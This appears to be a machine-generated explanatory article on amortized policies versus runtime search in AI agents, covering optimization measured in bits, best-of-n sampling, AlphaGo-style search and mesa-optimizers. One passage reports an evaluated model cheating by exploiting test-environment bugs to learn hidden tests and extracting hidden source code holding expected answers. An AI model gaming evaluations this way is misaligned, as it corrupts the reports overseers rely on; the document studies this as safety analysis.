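# Amortized policies, runtime search and how strongly AI agents optimize

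## Background: policies, planners and language-model agents

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes actions to achieve a goal, such as winning at chess or repairing a program. Some agents respond to a situation directly with an action they learned to take in training. Others search by listing several possible actions, scoring each one and taking the best. Most agents in wide use today are language models with access to tools, and they can mix the two methods so thoroughly that it is hard to tell how much a given agent searches.

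Two couriers each deliver a parcel to the same office every morning. The first has driven the route two hundred times and now drives it from habit. The second checks a map before each trip, estimates how long several routes would take and picks the quickest. On an ordinary morning both may drive the same streets, and a bystander could not tell them apart. But the first courier spent months on slow trips and wrong turns and now spends almost no time planning, while the second spends ten minutes planning every morning. If the city closes a bridge on the usual route, the first courier will drive up to the barrier, while the second will avoid it if the map is up to date. Only the second courier could use an extra hour before the trip, by checking another fifty routes.

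Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, borrowed names for these two methods from Bayesian statistics. Accountants amortize a large one-off cost by spreading it over years of use. A habit similarly spreads the effort of learning over every later trip, so it is an *amortized policy*. Choosing with the map is *runtime search*, and a system that picks its actions that way is a *planner*. People use both methods. Millidge cites work in cognitive science suggesting that they act from habit when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and that they can plan when the task is new and they have the energy.

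### Basic terms

A *policy* is any rule that takes in a situation and returns an action. "At the bakery, turn left" is part of the habit courier's policy. A language model also has a policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a program picks one and adds it to the text.

During *training*, developers adjust the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, until the model behaves as they want. At *runtime*, the model does its work, normally with the parameters fixed. For the courier, training was the first few months on the job, and runtime is this morning's delivery.

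In *reinforcement learning*, a system attempts a task, a program or a judge gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model this way on a crafting game. The model received starting materials and the name of an item, and its reward depended on whether it made that item.

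An *objective* is the measure that ranks the options, such as minutes to the office door. It can exist outside the agent's head, as when a dispatcher writes it on the delivery slip or a programmer puts it into a route-planning app. The reward in reinforcement learning is also an objective, and it may go unused after training. Similarly, the habit courier could drive without thinking about speed, even though the practice that formed the habit favoured quick routes.

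*Search* means generating options, scoring them against an objective and choosing among them. A chess program builds a tree of its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its answers to those replies and so on, then plays the move that leads to the best results. With thirty legal moves at every turn, there are 900 ways to play the next two moves and 810,000 to play the next four, so a planner is limited mainly by *compute*, the amount of calculation it can do. Millidge notes that with enough compute, a program can search the tree to any depth.

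People measure compute in arithmetic operations, machine-hours, tokens or money. Anthropic's product page for its most capable public model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. A session in which the model writes half a million tokens therefore costs $20, plus the cost of the tokens it reads.

### Language-model agents

A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes an agent as a model that uses tools in a loop and sees the result of each step before it chooses the next. For example, a *language-model agent* fixing a bug opens a file, edits a line, runs the tests, reads which ones failed and edits again. It stops when it judges the work complete, or when it reaches a cap on the number of rounds, if the developers set one. Anthropic calls a system an agent only if the model directs its own steps, and a workflow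 if a programmer has laid out the steps in advance. The programmer of a workflow therefore mostly determines how much work the system will do, whereas an agent decides much of this as it runs.

The program around the model is the *scaffold*, which many developers call a harness. It gives the model its tools and manages the loop, as the research organization METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of how hard a task agents can complete. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) shows how much a scaffold can control. An always-on agent is idle most of the time, using no tokens, though it seems to its user to work around the clock. When an event arrives, such as a timer going off, the scaffold puts it in an inbox, and a background program picks it up and starts a run. The model does the task, the system saves a record of what happened,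 and the agent goes idle again. Because the scaffold controls when the model runs and what carries over between runs, any estimate of how hard "the agent" optimizes has to cover the model and the scaffold together.

A *subagent* is another model instance that an agent starts and gives part of its task. In the system that Gandhi and colleagues built, the agent works by writing and running short Python programs, which can call a function that launches a new copy of the same model on a subtask the agent specifies. The copy starts with an empty context window (the text a model can take in at once), does its part and returns a result, which the parent's program can store, transform or pass to another copy. Copies can launch further copies. The model chooses how many to start and what each should do, but the researchers limited how deep the chain could go and how many steps each copy could take.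 The instance that hands out the work and combines the results is the *orchestrator*.

How much compute a session uses depends partly on a setting and partly on the agent's choices. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, describes five effort levels from "low" to "max". The level affects how much the model thinks, how many tokens it uses and how many tool calls it makes. Most of the gain in capability comes by "high", the middle level. On Anthropic's internal coding evaluations, the next level up raised scores only slightly while using many more tokens. The guide also has a section for developers whose sessions start more subagents than the task needs, so the setting evidently does not fully determine compute use.

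By late 2026, agents that work for days and coordinate subagents are routine. In *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), OpenAI announced a managed service for agents that run for days, handling files and executing code, with a harness that coordinates subagents. Anthropic found in its own testing that Claude Fable 5.2 can work for days on loosely defined engineering tasks and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. In November 2026, the company reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model had taken 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

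Ordinary customers work the same way on a smaller scale. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent. More than 10% of them manage three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week. The share of individual users who hand over at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

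The 30 hours for Fermat's Last Theorem are the time the system spent, whereas METR's *time horizon* measures task difficulty. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than the experts on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for two hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

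Agents can run for a long time without being dependable. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems can now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to later OpenAI figures reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Even so, Udinmwen reports that top researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

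### Why the strength of optimization matters for safety

*Optimization strength* is how far up the ranking of possible outcomes a system gets. The best of three routes is probably decent, while the best of three million is close to the best possible by whatever measure ranked them. But that measure may leave out something important. If the dispatcher asks only for the fewest minutes, the quickest of three ordinary routes is a sensible road, but the quickest of three million may cut across a school playground or go the wrong way up a slip road, because the dispatcher never thought to rule those out. A weak search does not reach such routes, so nobody notices the gap in the instruction until someone searches harder.

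People who test AI systems regularly find solutions of this kind. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. As in the playground example, both solutions aimed for a good score in a way the designers did not intend. They are weaker evidence about search, since the model may have compared many approaches before choosing these, or training may have left it with a habit of probing the test environment. METR adds that the prompts in the scaffold can also affect the rate of cheating.

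How much developers can learn from watching an agent depends partly on whether it searches at runtime or uses an amortized policy. Millidge argues that a planner, given enough compute, can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour. Good behaviour with little compute is then a poor guide to how it will behave with much more. An amortized agent's behaviour depends on how well its network generalizes from the training data, and in new situations it is likely to act much as it did before. More training compute mostly makes it a more exact model of the solutions it learned from. Millidge concludes that such agents are "likely much safer overall". Many people hold the related view that an agent with little capacity to search will have modest aims.

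Part of the reassurance comes from how current neural networks work. They produce each token in a single pass with a fixed number of steps, which leaves little room for the branching and repetition that a powerful search needs. Millidge noted a limitation in this argument at the time, which is that information can carry over from one pass to the next through the text the model writes, and scratchpads and external memory exist for this purpose. A language-model agent in 2026 has a scratchpad, a Python interpreter and a function that starts more agents.

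### The two questions

An agent that does not search may still be able to strengthen its own optimization by using tools. Suppose the habit courier also has the habit of opening the route app at a barrier and following the line on the screen. Opening the app is as automatic as turning left at the bakery. The courier still compares no routes, but the app compares thousands, and the courier drives the best one. Similarly, a language-model agent can write a ten-line program that tries a million settings and keeps the best, start fifty subagents on the same problem, or think for longer before it answers. *Escalation* is when an agent raises its own effort or resources in the middle of a task. This definition leaves open how much optimization each move adds and whether to credit the agent or the tool.

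An agent may not need an explicit goal of optimizing harder in order to do so. At a barrier, one courier opens the app because they want the best possible route and don't trust their own map-reading. Another opens it out of habit, and both drive down the same street. If escalation requires an explicit goal, developers can look for that goal in a model's written reasoning or its behaviour under test, and be somewhat reassured if they don't find it. If habit is enough, the absence of the goal tells them little, and they have to look at which tools the agent can reach, what budget it has and which habits its training rewarded.

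## Amortized policies and runtime search: the distinction and its hard cases

The habit courier and the map courier differ in when they optimize and what they adjust. To state both differences exactly, let $x$ be the situation (this morning's roads), $y$ a possible action (a route) and $J(y;x)$ the quantity the courier tries to minimize (minutes to the office door).

### The two optimization problems

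A planner takes in the situation and then solves

$$y^*(x) = \arg\min_{y} J(y;x),$$

which means that it looks for the action with the lowest cost. Tomorrow brings a different $x$, and the planner has to solve the problem again.

An amortized policy comes from one larger optimization that ends before the work begins. The developers choose a function $f_\phi$, usually a neural network with parameters $\phi$, and collect a dataset $D$ of situations paired with good solutions. Training then looks for the parameters that bring the function's outputs closest to those solutions on average:

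$$\hat\phi = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)\sim D}\big[L(y^*, f_\phi(x))\big].$$

Here $L$ measures how far an output is from the recorded solution, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. Training minimizes over parameters rather than over actions, as the planner does. At runtime the policy only has to compute $f_{\hat\phi}(x)$. The second formula doesn't include the cost $J$, so the policy doesn't need access to $J$ at runtime.

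Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* states the same pair in the language of Bayesian statistics, where the problem is to infer hidden causes $\theta$ from a data point $x$:

$$\theta^*_{\text{direct}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\theta;x)\,\|\,p(x,\theta)\big], \qquad \theta^*_{\text{amortized}} = \arg\min_\phi \mathbb{E}_{p(D)}\big[L(\theta^*, f_\phi(x))\big].$$

The first formula selects the distribution $q$ that best matches a statistical model $p$, as measured by KL divergence. The second fits a function to data points with known answers. One reader pointed out in the comments that the second formula has $\theta$ on its left side although the right side selects $\phi$, and proposed a version in terms of actions and losses much like the one above.

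Millidge's definition assumes that someone already has the solutions. Often nobody does, and Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes a second way to train, which scores the function's outputs directly by their cost:

$$\hat\phi = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[J(f_\phi(x);x)\big].$$

The habit courier learned this way, from slow and quick mornings, without ever seeing a list of best routes. The two kinds of training also treat mistakes differently. Suppose two wrong turns are equally far from the right street, but one adds a minute and the other ends at a river. Training on recorded solutions can penalize them equally, because $L$ measures only that distance, while training on the cost penalizes the second far more.

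Either way, one function has to serve every situation, and it usually does somewhat worse than solving each problem separately. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) calls this loss the *amortization gap*. In the notation here, it is

$$\min_{\phi}\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(f_\phi(x);x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_y J(y;x)\big],$$

which is never negative, because the second term allows a fresh choice for every $x$. In return the policy is fast. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds to produce solutions for a batch of 1,024 problems, and solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

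Developers of language models use both methods, sometimes with the same objective. They train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Rejection sampling uses it for runtime search. The language model writes perhaps a hundred answers to a question, and a program keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead produces an amortized policy, by adjusting the language model until its first answer tends to get a high predicted rating.

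### Where the term came from

The word "amortized" came into machine learning through inference, the problem of working out hidden causes from observations. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) described algorithms that do computation in advance to answer a wide range of later questions quickly. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) contrasted this approach with "memoryless" algorithms, which repeat the full calculation even when they get the same question twice.

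They also tested whether people reuse their inferences. They told 146 volunteers about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. Each officer below the top would defect with probability 0.7 if their superior had defected, and 0.3 otherwise. Some volunteers answered a simple question about one officer before a harder question that contained it, and others answered them in the reverse order. When the simple question came first, answers to it helped predict answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). In the reverse order there was no significant correlation. In a second experiment, people answered the harder question faster when they could reuse an earlier result. The effects are modest, but they fit the idea that people store the results of reasoning and build on them.

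Amortized inference became widespread with the variational autoencoder, a 2013 design in which a neural network learns to estimate each data point's hidden causes in one step. Millidge extended the contrast to debates about how advanced AI systems might behave.

### What unlimited compute would do

A planner with unlimited compute can check every action, so it finds the best one by its objective. Millidge argues that an amortized policy instead approaches the best estimate of the solution given its training data. In his example, someone asks a language model trained on internet text up to 2022 for a textbook from the year 2100. Further training brings the model's output closer to what people in 2022 would have written if they were imagining that textbook, which may be far from what the real one would contain.

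Even with unlimited computation, a planner finds only the action that is best according to its model of the world. If it plans with an old map, more computation will not reveal a newly closed bridge. Small errors in a long plan also compound quickly, so practical planners usually take one step, observe the result and plan again, as a comment on Millidge's post explains.

The limit for amortized policies assumes a fixed dataset. Another commenter objected that developers of a reinforcement-learning agent would spend extra compute mainly on gathering more experience, so unlimited compute would also mean unlimited data, including data about outcomes that no human ever produced. This objection seems right. Under the cost-based formula from Amos, a flexible enough network with enough experience of every situation could close the amortization gap, and the policy would then act exactly as the planner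 does. Millidge's contrast is sharpest for a system that imitates a fixed body of text and much weaker for one that learns by trial and error which actions score well.

### Reinforcement learning and hybrid systems

Reinforcement learning has older terms for nearly the same division. A *model-based* method uses a model of its environment to predict where actions will lead, and usually plans with it. A *model-free* method learns from rewards which actions tend to work, without predicting their consequences. Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), matches model-free methods to amortization and model-based methods to optimizing afresh each time "rather cleanly (although not perfectly)".

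*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) separates how a method optimizes from what it produces, which can be a policy for the next action or a plan covering many actions. Most model-free methods learn policies, and most planning algorithms compute a new plan each time. But some methods from control engineering compute a new policy for each state, and a network could also learn to output whole plans. Millidge and colleagues found no established algorithms of that last kind, though they compared it to the fixed action patterns of animals. A long plan is therefore weak evidence of search, since a system may have learned to produce the whole plan without searching.

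Many of the strongest systems combine the two methods. AlphaGo, the program that beat the European Go champion, is the standard example. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so an exhaustive search would have to cover roughly $250^{150}$ sequences. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used two learned networks to make the search manageable. A *policy network*, trained on 30 million positions from human games, suggests which moves deserve attention. A *value network* estimates who will win from a given position, so that the program need not play every line to the end. To choose a move, AlphaGo runs many simulations, each with four steps:

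1. Starting from the current position, it follows the moves it has already explored. At each turn it takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers: the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and a bonus proportional to prior / (1 + visits), where the prior is the policy network's probability for the move.
2. When it reaches a position at the edge of the explored tree, it can add that position and run the policy network on it once to get priors for the next moves.
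3. It evaluates the position by mixing the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game, which a faster and cruder policy plays to the end.
4. It uses this evaluation to update the averages and visit counts of every move on the path.

After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move it visited most often.

The bonus shrinks as a move is visited more, so the policy network's learned preferences guide the search at first and simulation results can outweigh them later. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.1, and the bonus equals prior / (1 + visits). Before any simulations, A's bonus is six times as large as B's, so the search tries A first. After eleven visits with an average result of 0.45, A's total is 0.45 + 0.6/12 = 0.50. If B has had one visit with a result of 0.50, its total is 0.50 + 0.1/2 = 0.55, so the next simulation goes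 to B.

AlphaZero, a successor that also plays chess and shogi, feeds the results of search back into the policy. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it a single network that outputs both move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an estimated result $v$. The program plays against itself, choosing every move by search, and training adjusts the network to reduce

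$$(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p},$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term compares the estimate with the actual result $z$. The second pulls the network's probabilities towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the probabilities that the search gave to each move. This is amortization as Millidge defines it, with a planner supplying the solutions. The better network then guides the next search, which supplies better solutions, so the training data keep improving. The learned part also makes the search far more selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program that it defeated.

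### Learned optimizers, selection and control

AlphaZero searches because its programmers wrote a search algorithm. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked whether training could produce a network that searches even though nobody designed it to. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic", since it depends on what happens inside a system, not on how well the system performs.

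*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls the training algorithm the *base optimizer*. A trained network that is itself an optimizer is a *mesa-optimizer*, from the Greek for "below". Its objective can differ from the one its developers trained it on. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and its behavior won't show which until it meets a blue door. In Millidge's terms, the worry is that amortizing can create a planner inside the policy.

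A toy model in the paper shows when training would favour this. Let $P$ be the total optimization that training supplies, in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still in the running. Let $N$ be the number of situations that each need a different policy, $s$ the bits of search that the network does at runtime, and $f(s)$ the bits that training must spend to build that ability. Training then favours the $s$ that maximizes

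$$\frac{P-f(s)}{N}+s.$$

Only the first term is divided by $N$, because training has to share its tuning among all the situations, while a search at runtime can concentrate on the situation at hand. Suppose $P$ is 1,000 bits and each bit of search ability takes ten bits of training. With two situations, tuning alone gives each of them 500 bits, while putting all the training into search gives each only 100. The two methods give the same amount at ten situations, and with a hundred, tuning gives each situation 10 bits while search still gives 100.

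Hubinger and colleagues stress that the model makes questionable simplifications. They expect memory to favour learned search, because a system that can save intermediate results has longer to finish its computation. But they expect learned search to be discouraged by a penalty on computing time. They leave open whether a system must search to pursue a coherent objective.

Abram Demski took up that last point in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A *selection* process can try any option, get feedback on its quality, and try another, and only its final output matters. Training a neural network works this way. A *control* process gets only one path through the world, and every step matters. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't try out several flights before choosing one. It may steer using formulas alone, without any search, and so fall outside the definition by Hubinger and colleagues even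 though it pursues its target effectively. Demski thinks that systems start to resemble agents before they begin to search.

Selection and control often contain one another. A chess program is a controller during a match, where it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by selecting among imagined ones. Training is a selection process that produces controllers. A search algorithm also acts as a controller, because each evaluation uses compute and it must choose what to try next. An amortized policy is typically a controller that selection produced but that does no selection itself. Demski's terms do not map exactly onto Millidge's, however, since a thermostat is a controller but needs no training. The word "selective" can also mislead, because *Optimisation*, a post from May 2026, uses it for behaviour that a past process picked for its results, which is close to amortization, whereas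 Demski's "selection" includes search at runtime.

### Four hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply to a habit or a chess engine, but they require more care when a system's search happens earlier, is hidden, or runs in another program.

| Case | Does it search at runtime? | Where the search happens | Where the objective is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table filled by a planner | No | In the planner, beforehand | In the planner's scoring rule |
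| Network that looks ahead in one forward pass | Yes, if it compares options | In the network's internal activity | In the weights |
| Written step-by-step reasoning | Yes, if it compares options | In the text, over many passes | In the prompt, the text and the weights |
| Policy that calls a solver | Yes, as a whole system | In the solver | In the problem that the policy gives the solver |

Suppose a planner works out the best tic-tac-toe move for every position and a programmer stores the answers in a table. The table is small, with at most 19,683 entries, because each of the nine squares holds a cross, a nought or a blank. A program that looks up its moves in the table plays exactly as the planner would, but without comparing any moves during play. Gershman and Goodman treat such caching as a simple form of amortized inference, and Hubinger and colleagues note that a model which learns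 a separate output for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, a planner given the new rule plays well at once, while the lookup program keeps playing the old moves until someone refills the table.

A neural network can also search within a single pass from input to output, called a *forward pass*. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a game-playing network with a small tree search built into its calculations. Training might produce a similar search in a network that wasn't designed to have one. To count as searching, the network has to represent several moves, score where they lead and use the scores to determine its output. A network that only predicts the consequences of a single move isn't searching. The number of layers would limit how many steps ahead a network could search, though it could consider many moves in parallel.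 A network that relies on learned responses might choose the same moves as one that searches, so researchers would have to examine its internal activity to determine which it is doing.

Written reasoning gets around the limit on depth. When a language model writes out three plans, lists the drawbacks of each and then picks one, the search takes place in the text, although each token comes from an ordinary forward pass. The prompt may state the objective, the reasoning may refine it, and the weights supply the judgement that one drawback matters more than another. Millidge regards this kind of prompting as eliciting "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability". Length alone is a poor sign of planning, because a model can also write a page of algebra in which every line follows from the last and no alternative appears. The algebra takes more compute than a short answer and may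 be more accurate, but it involves no search in the text. A written comparison can also mislead if the model's choice was already fixed before it listed the alternatives.

In the last case, a model turns a delivery problem into a list of addresses and a cost per kilometre, then passes it to a route-finding program. One commenter asked Millidge how to classify a system that writes a program to solve its problem, and suggested it might be a form of amortized optimization. As with the courier who opens the route app out of habit, the model may not compare any routes itself, but the model and solver together perform runtime search. Hubinger and colleagues had considered a related design, in which a learned system provides only the objective and a fixed algorithm does the optimizing. This makes the objective easy to read, but the policy still has to specify it correctly.

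### Objections and replies

Some writers regard the two methods as ends of a spectrum. Amos describes *semi-amortized* models, which use the objective at runtime. One common design starts from a learned guess and improves it in $K$ small steps. It is fully amortized when $K=0$ and mostly search when $K$ is very large, with no natural cutoff in between. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, is also hard to classify. It learns to estimate the future reward of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate, so it compares options at runtime, but without simulating what would follow from them. Millidge counts it as amortized, though it could also fairly be called a shallow search.

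The amount of search varies continuously, but a single scale from habit to planning has no good place for AlphaGo, which relies heavily on both. It is clearer to measure optimization in training and at runtime separately. Even a little search makes a practical difference, because once a system consults an explicit objective as it acts, someone can change its behaviour by changing the objective, without retraining it.

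Other critics object to Millidge's claim that current networks have little room for search inside a forward pass. One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a search requires, that the space of possible feed-forward networks is large and rich, and that language models imitate goal-directed people well enough to suggest something close to search. A second commenter answered that large-scale training could instead produce heuristics that look goal-directed without comparing anything. Neither argument is conclusive, because both infer the network's internal process from its behaviour or architecture, and nobody in the exchange had observed that process. The exchange does show that the training method cannot settle the question either, since a network fitted to a dataset of solutions may still become a planner if planning was the easiest way to reproduce them.

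The broadest objection is that any behaviour can be described as modelling a distribution. A chess engine that always plays the best move it finds can be described as a model that gives that move a probability of one. If the description fits everything, calling a system "just" a model of its data provides no reassurance. Any behaviour can also be described as optimization. For example, Hubinger and colleagues observe that a bottle cap perfectly maximizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

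Both redescriptions cover only what a system does, while Millidge's distinction is about how the system produces that behavior. This difference is testable. If the chess engine runs for ten times as long, its moves may change, and its supposed distribution would have to change too, whereas the lookup table returns the same move however long it has. The objection does refute the idea that fitting a distribution is harmless in itself. AlphaZero's network learned its distribution from the results of a search, and a policy trained on solutions no one would want will learn to produce them too.

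## How to measure how strongly an agent optimizes

A planner and a lookup table can play the same moves, so a measure that applies to both has to be based on results. The standard measure compares what an agent achieved with what would be expected by chance.

### Optimization in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed counting the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent reached and dividing by the number of possible outcomes. A smaller share means stronger optimization, and a logarithm turns the share into bits:

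$$\text{bits} = -\log_2\big(\text{share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached}\big).$$

Suppose 1,024 routes lead to the office and the courier takes the eighth quickest. Eight routes are at least as good, which is a share of 1/128, so the courier achieved 7 bits. Each further bit halves the share. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives the example of a one-in-a-million result, which comes to 19.9 bits. The quickest route is worth 10 bits, the maximum here however much the courier plans. On an easy task, therefore, an agent can put in many times more effort and still get the same score.

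The number of bits depends on how outcomes are ranked. If the courier's route ranks 512th for scenery, the same drive achieved 7 bits of speed and 1 bit of scenery. The number also depends on the baseline, or what counts as chance. The 1/128 assumes a random choice among routes that reach the office. If chance instead means turning at random at every junction, and one such drive in a thousand reaches the office, the share falls to 1/128,000 and the courier's score rises to 17 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* raises this problem by asking what "a million random tries" would consist of. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the baseline an explicit part of the definition, as a default distribution over outcomes. This distribution can describe what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action.

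For a language model, the choice of baseline determines whether the measurement includes optimization done in training. Even a dull sentence represents hundreds of bits when compared with random strings of letters, nearly all of them from training. If the baseline is instead the same model's ordinary first attempt, only the work done at runtime counts. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction for the chess computer Deep Blue, between its programmers' one-time effort and the optimization it had to do in each game. Measuring how much an agent strengthened itself during a task therefore requires the model's own first attempt as the baseline.

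Someone who picks the ranking after seeing the outcome can find optimization in any outcome. Any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, and a ranking that puts the observed sequence first gives it 30 bits. Yudkowsky's remedy is to count the length of the description of a system's goals and capability, and to accept that description only if it shortens the account of what the system does by more than its own length. One commenter added that a high bit count is weak evidence of an optimizer unless one also knows what an optimizer would have achieved. If any optimizer present would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

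Other commenters objected that the measure ignores how many trials the search takes. One pointed out that wealth also lets people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky accepted that bits are not the same as intelligence, which he defined as *efficient* optimization across many domains. A later commenter suggested using *power* for the effect an observer sees and *effort* for the resources the search used. Escalation raises effort by definition, and measuring bits can show whether it also raised power.

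Bits also don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. Going from the eighth quickest route to the fourth always adds one bit, whether it saves ten seconds or ten minutes.

### Keeping the best of n samples

The simplest way to gain bits at runtime is rejection sampling, also called *best-of-n sampling*, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ independent answers. Each possible answer has a number $u$ between 0 and 1, the fraction of the model's answers that score below it. A random answer's $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The chance that all $n$ answers fall below some level $t$ is $t^n$, so the best answer's $u$ is $n/(n+1)$ on average. This means that an average of $1/(n+1)$ of the model's answers score above it. With 100 samples that fraction is 1/101, which corresponds to $\log_2 101$, or about 6.7 bits.

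Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that an answer selected from $n$ samples beats a fresh answer from the same model with probability at most $n/(n+1)$, or about 99% for 100 samples.

Researchers also measure how far selection shifts the distribution of answers, using the KL divergence. This averages, over the answers that selection produces, the logarithm of how much more likely each one became. With 100 samples the very best answer becomes almost 100 times as likely as before, and ln 100 is 4.6. Answers a little below the top gain less, which brings the average down to

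$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 3.6 nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.) Many papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the score favours 1. After 100 samples the program returns 1 practically every time, yet the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the probability of a 1 can at most double. The formula works well when the samples rarely repeat. If no single answer has a probability above one in a million, their bound puts the error for 100 samples at no more than 0.02 nats. A page of prose easily meets that condition, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't.

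Best-of-n gets expensive quickly. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, a 1,000-token answer costs four cents:

| Samples | Average share above the best | Bits | Divergence, at most | Cost of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/11 | 3.5 | 1.4 nats | $0.40 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 6.7 | 3.6 nats | $4 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 | 10.0 | 5.9 nats | $40 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,001 | 19.9 | 12.8 nats | $40,000 |

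Drawing ten times as many samples adds only about 3.3 bits of optimization, whatever the initial number of samples. If agents could only sample and select, a spending cap would limit how strongly they optimize fairly well.

### Searching with structure

An agent that chooses its tests well can optimize more strongly than one that samples at random. Suppose an agent is tuning a program that has 20 on-off switches, and each switch adds or removes a fixed amount of speed whatever the others are set to. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. The agent tests the program once with every switch off, then once with each switch on by itself. After these 21 tests it knows which switches help, and turning on exactly those gives it the fastest combination, which amounts to 20 bits of optimization. Testing 21 random combinations and keeping the fastest would give about 4.5 bits, and random sampling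 would need around a million tests to do as well.

The trick depends on the additive score. If one combination scores and all the others score nothing, flipping switches one at a time doesn't show which are set correctly, and the agent has to try about half a million combinations on average. Most real problems lie between these two cases. If two switches help only when both are on, the one-at-a-time method rejects each of them and ends with a good combination that isn't the best. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* similarly pointed out that finding the top of a single hill is easier than finding the highest of many peaks, even when both summits are equally rare among all locations. Yudkowsky replied that the measure deliberately leaves out the structure of the problem, because a problem that is hard for one searcher may be trivial for another.

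So we can't infer much about an agent's strength from the number of tests or model calls unless we also know its method. An agent that has learned to test one switch at a time gets 20 bits, while a random sampler gets fewer than five from the same number of tests. An amortized policy that has already learned the right settings needs no tests.

### Go, Hex and chess

Board games offer the cleanest measurements of what search adds to a trained network, because researchers can turn off the search without changing the network. Researchers usually report *Elo ratings*, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. A player rated 200 points higher is expected to win about 75% of games.

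AlphaGo Zero was a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained it for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. They then entered it in a tournament twice, once using tree search for five seconds a move and once playing the move to which the network gave the highest probability. The network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the weaker player would win about one game in 200,000, although ratings this far apart are estimated through chains of matches against players in between.

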